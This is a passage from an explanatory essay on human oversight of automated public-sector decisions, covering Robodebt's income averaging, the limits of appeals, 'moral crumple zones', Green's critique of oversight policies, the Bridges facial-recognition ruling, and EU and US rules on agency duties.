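Fraud prevention is a more serious reason for withholding some information. If DWP published the criteria it uses to select Universal Credit claims for review, some claimants could adjust their answers to avoid being selected. The ICO accepts a similar argument in recruitment, where too much detail could let candidates "game the system". The GDPR allows national law to restrict these rights for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting social security, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact.

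But an agency can tell Ruth why it refused her without revealing why it selected her for a check. Fraudsters learn very little from an explanation that the income limit is monthly and that the office counted two payments. The argument for secrecy is much weaker once the agency has decided against someone, because she then has to answer a specific finding.

### How Robodebt made debts out of averages

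People could appeal under Australia's Robodebt scheme, and many of those who did were right, but the scheme continued. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The Department of Human Services took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. If this average was higher than the income the person had declared for a fortnight, the system could treat the difference as undeclared earnings. But the law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

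In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a student earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work, claims benefit for the other 13 and correctly declares no income. Averaging treats her as earning A$500 in every fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty raises this to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the commission.

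Averaging income over a year would give the right answer for Ruth, whose pay is steady and only looks irregular by calendar month, but the wrong one for the student. The department had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income, but it dropped that check under Robodebt.

Robodebt also removed most of the staff from the review process. Before it, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest discrepancies and the greatest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. The commission called "removing the human element" a key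 factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt, taking on work that officers had done before. They needed records going back as long as five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

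Many people never responded to the department, including about 60% of recipients in the 2015 pilot, according to a government summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some had moved, and others thought their dealings with the benefits agency were long over. The system averaged their income anyway. Other people logged in and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, but were not warned that the system would spread it over fortnights when they had not worked. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

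Robodebt did not require advanced technology. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions. Averaging can be explained in one sentence, so complexity can't account for the debt notices' failure to explain the calculation. Restoring a manual step before the calculation of an averaged debt in 2017 was not enough, because the government kept averaging, and an official who correctly applied a wrong rule would still get a wrong debt.

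### Why appeals did not stop it

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging was an unlawful way to establish a debt, and he did so four more times that year. According to the commission's count, reported in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal was not satisfied in 431 decisions that debts were accurate, because the department had used averaging. It accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, without considering the legal provisions that Carney had examined.

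The department corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed but kept using averaging for everyone else. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it thought Carney was wrong, but that decision would have been public. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the results, so a person with an identical debt had no way to learn that someone had already won. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

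A body that investigates a whole scheme should catch problems that single appeals miss, but officials can mislead it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and reported that the system complied with the law, and ministers cited that report against their critics for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

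Court cases ended income averaging, though the department nearly avoided a ruling there too. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case. An agency can do this with anyone whose challenge threatens the rule itself, giving each a good result without a ruling on the rule. A second case, Amato, was settled that November with a court declaration that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. A class action brought further compensation, but SBS News reported that about 45% of the recipients got less than A$100 of it.

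### A high success rate and few corrections

Of the 545 tribunal decisions in the commission's count, 431 went against averaging, which is 79%. An official who saw only that figure might think that appeals were working well. But 431 is only about 0.1% of the 381,000 people who eventually got money back. (The comparison is rough. It leaves out debts that internal reviews corrected, and one person could have had more than one tribunal decision.)

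The same arithmetic applies to any programme. In an illustrative agency that takes 10,000 decisions, 1% of people appeal and 80% of them win. That makes 80 corrections, or 0.8% of all decisions. If 1,000 of the decisions were wrong, appeals corrected 8% of the errors. In general:

**Share of errors corrected = appeal rate × success rate ÷ error rate**

This assumes that everyone who wins an appeal was wrongly refused. Even if the tribunal ruled for every appellant, the share would rise only from 8% to 10%. Getting more of the wrongly refused people to appeal would raise it much more.

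The share of appeals that succeed can differ from the share of all decisions that are wrong. A success rate of 80% would overstate the agency's error rate if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An agency that concedes its weakest cases before the hearing will also lose fewer hearings without making fewer mistakes.

### Who appeals

The royal commission observed that people needed some understanding of what had happened, and "the confidence and capacity to seek review", to go to a tribunal. The department's documents made that understanding almost impossible. Many recipients had neither the means nor the ability to manage an online system. A disability federation argued in its submission (Rudd, 2023, *AFDO Submission Royal Commission to Robodebt Scheme February 2023*) that Robodebt had probably affected disabled people disproportionately, because they rely more on income support.

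These are good reasons to expect unequal access to appeals, but they don't show who actually appealed. Low income could make people more or less likely to appeal, since someone who can't pay the rent has more to gain from an appeal but less time and money to spend on one. An agency can check for unequal access by publishing appeal rates and success rates by income, language and disability, where it lawfully holds that information.

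An appeal system that treats every appellant fairly can still create a difference between groups if one group appeals less often. In a hypothetical case, an agency wrongly refuses 500 people in each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 20% of those people appeal. In group B, where fewer people read the agency's language well, 5% do. If 80% of the appeals succeed in both groups, the agency corrects 80 refusals in group A and 20 in group B, leaving 420 wrongful refusals in group A and 480 in group B.

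The agency could then make things worse by learning from its appeals. It would see four times as many proven errors in group A and might fix the software for that group first. If it trained a model on case records updated after appeals, group B's uncorrected refusals would still be labeled as correct.

Translated letters, telephone help and funded legal advice would reduce the gap. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support, and asked the government to recognise the value of community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. It also recommended that the agency generally stop recovering a debt while somebody disputes it. If recovery continues during a dispute, the people with the least savings have the strongest reason to give up and agree to pay.

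### Reviewing every refusal without being asked

An agency can avoid much of this problem by having a second officer automatically review every adverse decision. Suppose it refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. With the appeal figures above, appeals reverse 80 of the wrongful refusals. If second reviewers catch 40% of the errors, they reverse 400, including refusals of people who would never have appealed. Automatic review corrects more errors than appeals do if reviewers catch more than 8% of them, which even mediocre reviewers might manage.

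Reviewing all 10,000 refusals takes more staff time in total than handling appeals, but the time per correction could be similar. At 12 minutes each, the reviews take 2,000 hours, or 5 hours for each error corrected. If an appeal takes staff 5 hours, 100 appeals take 500 hours, or a little over 6 hours for each error corrected. These figures are invented. If the reviewers also wrongly overturn 3% of the 9,000 correct refusals, the agency pays 270 people who don't qualify.

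The larger weakness of automatic review is that the second officer usually sees the same file as the first. In an appeal, Ruth can explain that she gets paid every four weeks, and a claimant who missed a deadline can explain that they were in hospital. If the second officer has only the software's summary, the agency may pay for a second review that misses the same facts. Automatic review therefore works best as an addition to appeals, and the officer should be able to phone the claimant before confirming a refusal.

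That call is most useful when the person has not responded. Under Robodebt and Michigan's MIDAS, failing to respond could lead to a debt or a finding of fraud. An agency could instead send these cases to human review, since its system doesn't show whether someone has moved house or has something to hide.

An appeal can also lead to corrections in many other cases if the agency looks for similar ones. The royal commission recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal rulings with wider legal or policy significance and bring them to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish them. The Australian government accepted all the commission's recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Suppose the double payday caused 200 of 10,000 refusals in Ruth's office, and only Ruth and one other claimant appeal. If the agency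 corrects only their two files, 198 people remain without their allowance. As soon as Ruth wins, the agency could find the rest by searching for refused claims with two wage payments 28 days apart in one calendar month.

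## Who is responsible when a person signs off

Ruth wins her appeal, and the housing office has to work out why it refused her claim. The answer seems clear from the file, which records that a caseworker opened the claim, saw a recommendation to refuse it and clicked "refuse".

The agency is responsible to Ruth for the refusal because it was the agency's decision, whichever employee or program produced it. But the agency also has to decide whom to discipline, what to change and whether to claim money back from the vendor, and it can't decide any of that from the caseworker's click alone.

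| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Whether to open the payslips | Missing the double payday, if there was time to read them |
| Manager | Targets and workloads | Leaving too little time to read them |
| Agency leaders | The purchase, the calendar-month rule and the tests before launch | Using a rule that misreads four-weekly pay, without testing for it |
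| Vendor | The design of the summary and the warnings to customers | Leaving out the pay interval, or hiding a known fault |

How errors are spread among caseworkers helps to divide the blame. Suppose 40 caseworkers handled the 200 claims affected by the double payday. If each wrongly refused about five people, the cause is probably something they share, such as the software or the workload, and disciplining Ruth's caseworker would do little for the next 200 claimants. If two caseworkers made 120 of the errors, while colleagues with the same screen and a similar mix of claims caught most of theirs, those two should be asked to explain why they missed so many.

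### The moral crumple zone

An agency under pressure may blame only the person who signed off. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for someone in this position, who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her examples are industrial and transport accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators turned a fault into a partial meltdown by shutting off emergency pumps, because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators relied on a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks rather than shut down the reactor. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed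 it mainly on human error.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and crashed. Airbus had begun to replace those sensors but had not reached this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not malfunctioned, which left only the pilots to blame. Ruth's agency could similarly argue that its software correctly added up two payments in May and that only the caseworker failed.

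Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of them. Elish expects operators to become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system's failure, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. She studied how people perceive blame, mostly in the United States, not how courts assign liability, and her few selected accidents don't show how often this happens.

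A Detroit case that Green describes fits her account closely. Police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserved criticism, since nobody should make an arrest on such a match alone. But the chief and the companies had given the detective an unreliable tool, and they deflected the blame from themselves.

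Albright's study of Kentucky bail seems to show the opposite effect, since judges there apparently used a recommendation to shield themselves from criticism. Both effects can occur, because a recommendation protects an official while the institution defends the tool, but after a scandal the institution can say that the official should have checked. Ruth's caseworker could therefore get in trouble for overriding the software while the agency still defends it, and later for having followed it.

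### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green argues that governments create this problem through the rules they write. Of the 41 documents in his 2022 survey, 23 are proposed or enacted laws and eight are policy guidance. The other ten concern criminal justice risk assessments in the United States and the child protection tool in Allegheny County. He sorts the documents by what they require of the human.

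| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 | Most high-stakes tools already involve a person, and a token one may be enough |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | The Loomis ruling on COMPAS | People often override good advice and accept bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | The policies don't define it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

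These counts partly reflect where Green looked. All ten documents about the American tools fall under discretion, so the table doesn't show how common each approach is worldwide.

He first argues that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Judges have always been able to override recommendations and often do it badly, though that power is supposed to make review meaningful. In one experiment, people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its mistakes, though understanding the system is also supposed to help. Policies also tell reviewers not to depend on the software, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

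The other charge is that oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can praise software for outperforming people and then, when critics find errors, reply that people check it. Austria's employment service advertised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when challenged. Green finds the same contradiction in Loomis. The court valued COMPAS as a way to improve sentencing, which it can do only by changing sentences, but upheld the sentence because the score had made no difference to it.

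If a tool needs constant overriding, he would fix it or stop using it. He would object to some uses even if reviewers were perfect, because accurate software can still serve an unjust purpose, such as surveillance that violates people's rights.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. They point out that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This would have given suppliers a reason to say a human was involved without saying what the human did.

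### Permission before use

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency has to justify both the tool and the form of human review before using either. He does not want agencies to remove the reviewers and let the software decide.

The agency first asks whether the tool crosses a "red line", meaning a use that no amount of accuracy or review could make acceptable. Green considers police facial recognition one such use. Whether to use any other tool depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is.

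| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only people, with the tool's help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people, with the tool's help where research shows a benefit |

Adding up Ruth's income needs little discretion, so software could do it once the agency had tested the software on four-weekly pay. Deciding whether her circumstances amount to hardship belongs in the right-hand column.

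If people and software are to make decisions together, the agency must show that the combination improves those decisions. It would first test the combination on laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use the software. It would also need a plan to monitor the software after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The agency then publishes its case and waits for approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. The council first discusses a published report on the technology at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could follow their procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to the comments.

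This would make it harder for leaders to blame a caseworker, because their written claim that review works would be on record. But public approval is weak protection for people the public dislikes. A council could win votes by approving a fraud model that mostly burdens migrants. The proposal also puts the burden of proof only on the new arrangement, so an agency whose caseworkers decide badly without software could go on as before. Green replies that rejecting a tool doesn't oblige anyone to keep the status quo. That is true, but agencies short of money often keep it.

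### Three replies to Green

Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they improve decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles for reviewers, which is a reason to judge them by other standards too, such as how well they listen to Ruth and explain the refusal. This limits Green's first charge but not his second, since agencies usually present the reviewer as protection against errors. An agency that only wants someone to explain decisions should say so and find another way to catch errors.

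Another reply accepts that reviewers fail and proposes independent checks on their work. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it goes wrong. An outside auditor could run the planted-error tests, for instance, so that managers don't assess their own staff's work. To be effective, an independent checker also needs direct access to case records and the power to stop the system. Ofqual's external advisers couldn't change how the regulator applied its grading algorithm, and Australia's Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after a senior official misled the investigation.

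The third reply is that imperfect review is still better than none. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi argue this in *Better Together?*, an article on the EU AI Act that shares its title with the Colorado child protection trial. They concede that overseers may rely too heavily on the software, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but consider the extra safeguard preferable from a regulator's point of view. Imperfect review is better than none only where reviewers correct more harm than they add, and an agency has to measure whether they do.

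They also value oversight because it places a natural person, who can be liable, beside a system that can't. This aim is legitimate but uncomfortably close to what Elish warns about. Whether the person is accountable or just a convenient target depends on how much control they had. Their paper also criticises the AI Act for lacking provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole.

### The evidence since 2022

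Green wrote that the "vast majority" of research showed that people could not provide the oversight that policies called for. Some later research supports him. Most of the bail judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Recruiters and bankers in a European Commission study followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one.

*Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also tended to produce losses when the AI was better than the people and gains when it wasn't, which fits the old worry about asking people to check a machine that outperforms them.

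That is a demanding standard, though. Suppose officials alone decide 70% of cases correctly, software alone 80%, and the two together 77%. Review has made the software's decisions less accurate, but an agency that must by law have a person decide has gained seven percentage points in accuracy by adopting the tool.

Green's charge that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. Child protection staff in Colorado made better decisions with a score than without it, and the Dane County judge was right to reject much of the risk tool's advice. Green also advises agencies to assume review doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. That rule is much easier to defend, because success varies so much from one office to the next.

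The charge that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected without the promise of human review. DWP fits the charge because it relied on human review as its "ultimate safeguard" and kept its model, but Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check even though it also had human reviewers.

### Bridges and the human failsafe

In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), Britain's Court of Appeal rejected the promise of human review as an answer to questions about bias. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over cameras that scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. Software flagged possible matches, but officers could stop someone only after two people, including at least one police officer, had decided to act on the match.

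Part of Bridges's case relied on the *public sector equality duty* in the Equality Act 2010. Public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, so they must consider unequal effects before adopting a policy and while applying it. Bridges argued that facial recognition can produce more false matches for women and people from ethnic minorities, and that the police force had never tried to find out whether its own system did, though he did not claim that the software was biased.

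The lower court had rejected the argument, partly because it considered the officers an "important failsafe". The Court of Appeal disagreed for three reasons. The equality duty concerns the process an authority follows, so a check on individual matches can't satisfy it. People also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, and judges in criminal trials have to warn juries about this. And checking matches gave the force no information about bias in the software, which was the main complaint.

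An officer from the force had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the false alerts, 98.5% involved people he classed as white north European, and he concluded that he had seen no bias. But he did not know the ethnicity of the other people who had walked past, because the system deleted their data almost immediately to protect their privacy.

Suppose 9,900 white people and 100 people from ethnic minorities pass a camera, and it wrongly flags 99 of the white people and 2 of the people from minorities. About 98% of the false alerts involve white people, but the error rate is 2% for minorities and 1% for white people. The officer's figures could not rule out such a difference.

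The manufacturer could have helped but refused to release details of the faces used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. One of its managers said the data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups. An expert witness for Bridges replied that this information was not enough to assess bias. The Court of Appeal did not decide who was right. It called the secrecy perhaps understandable, but held that the police could not use it as an excuse, because an authority can't delegate the equality duty to a supplier.

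The judges declared that the force had failed to comply with the duty. Bridges also won on privacy and data protection grounds. The judges did not find the software biased or ban facial recognition. An authority that takes reasonable steps to investigate could satisfy the duty even if its system later turns out to be biased.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, say the dilemma is who should have to test a government algorithm for discrimination and prove it. Bridges could not have tested the software, because the manufacturer kept its training data secret. After the ruling, the authority has to make reasonable enquiries before anyone proves harm. If Ruth's British housing office were asked whether its software disadvantages cleaners from one ethnic group, it could not just answer that a caseworker reads every file.

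### Duties on the institution

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. They must then send the results to the regulator.

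In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) sets minimum practices for high-impact federal AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). These include testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, human oversight, staff training and assessment, and a way to appeal.

| | When it applies | Must the agency show that reviewers catch errors? | Does anyone outside have to approve? |
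|---|---|---|---|
| British equality duty | Before and during use | No, but it can't cite them instead of investigating bias | No, though courts can review compliance |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Before first use | No, it describes the oversight | No, it notifies the regulator |
| M-25-21 | Before and during use | Partly, since it must assess staff | No |
| Green's proposal | Before use | Yes | Yes, the public or an elected body |

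Article 27 suits Green's purpose less well than its name suggests. A housing office could describe its oversight by writing that "a trained caseworker reviews every refusal", without giving any evidence that the oversight works. The assessment would still help Ruth if it made the office list people with irregular pay among those at risk, because someone might then test the software on their claims. Like the Act's other duties for listed uses, Article 27 is due to apply from December 2027.

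### The American deadline

Under M-25-21, agencies had 365 days to document compliance and had to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the minimum practices, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The deadline passed on 3 April 2026.

FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to meet the requirements. Some had met them and others had a few steps left. Some had reclassified uses of AI, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

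Agencies can also grant waivers for systems that don't comply, but they have to track the waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly. At the National Archives, the chief AI officer can grant one only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, the National Law Review reports.

Reclassification deserves at least as much attention as waivers because it exempts a system from all the minimum practices. It can correct an honest mistake, such as labelling a harmless tool as high-impact. But the label depends on whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency might also seek reclassification by arguing that its caseworkers give the score little weight. Human oversight does not by itself exempt a system, but this argument could still remove the agency's duty to test whether caseworkers actually make the decisions.

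Suppose an agency starts with 20 high-impact uses. It completes the practices for 12, reclassifies six and waives requirements for two. It can truthfully report that it has met the deadline, although eight of the uses may lack some or all of the safeguards. Outsiders could judge those eight only if the agency published its reasons for each and the name of the official who signed.
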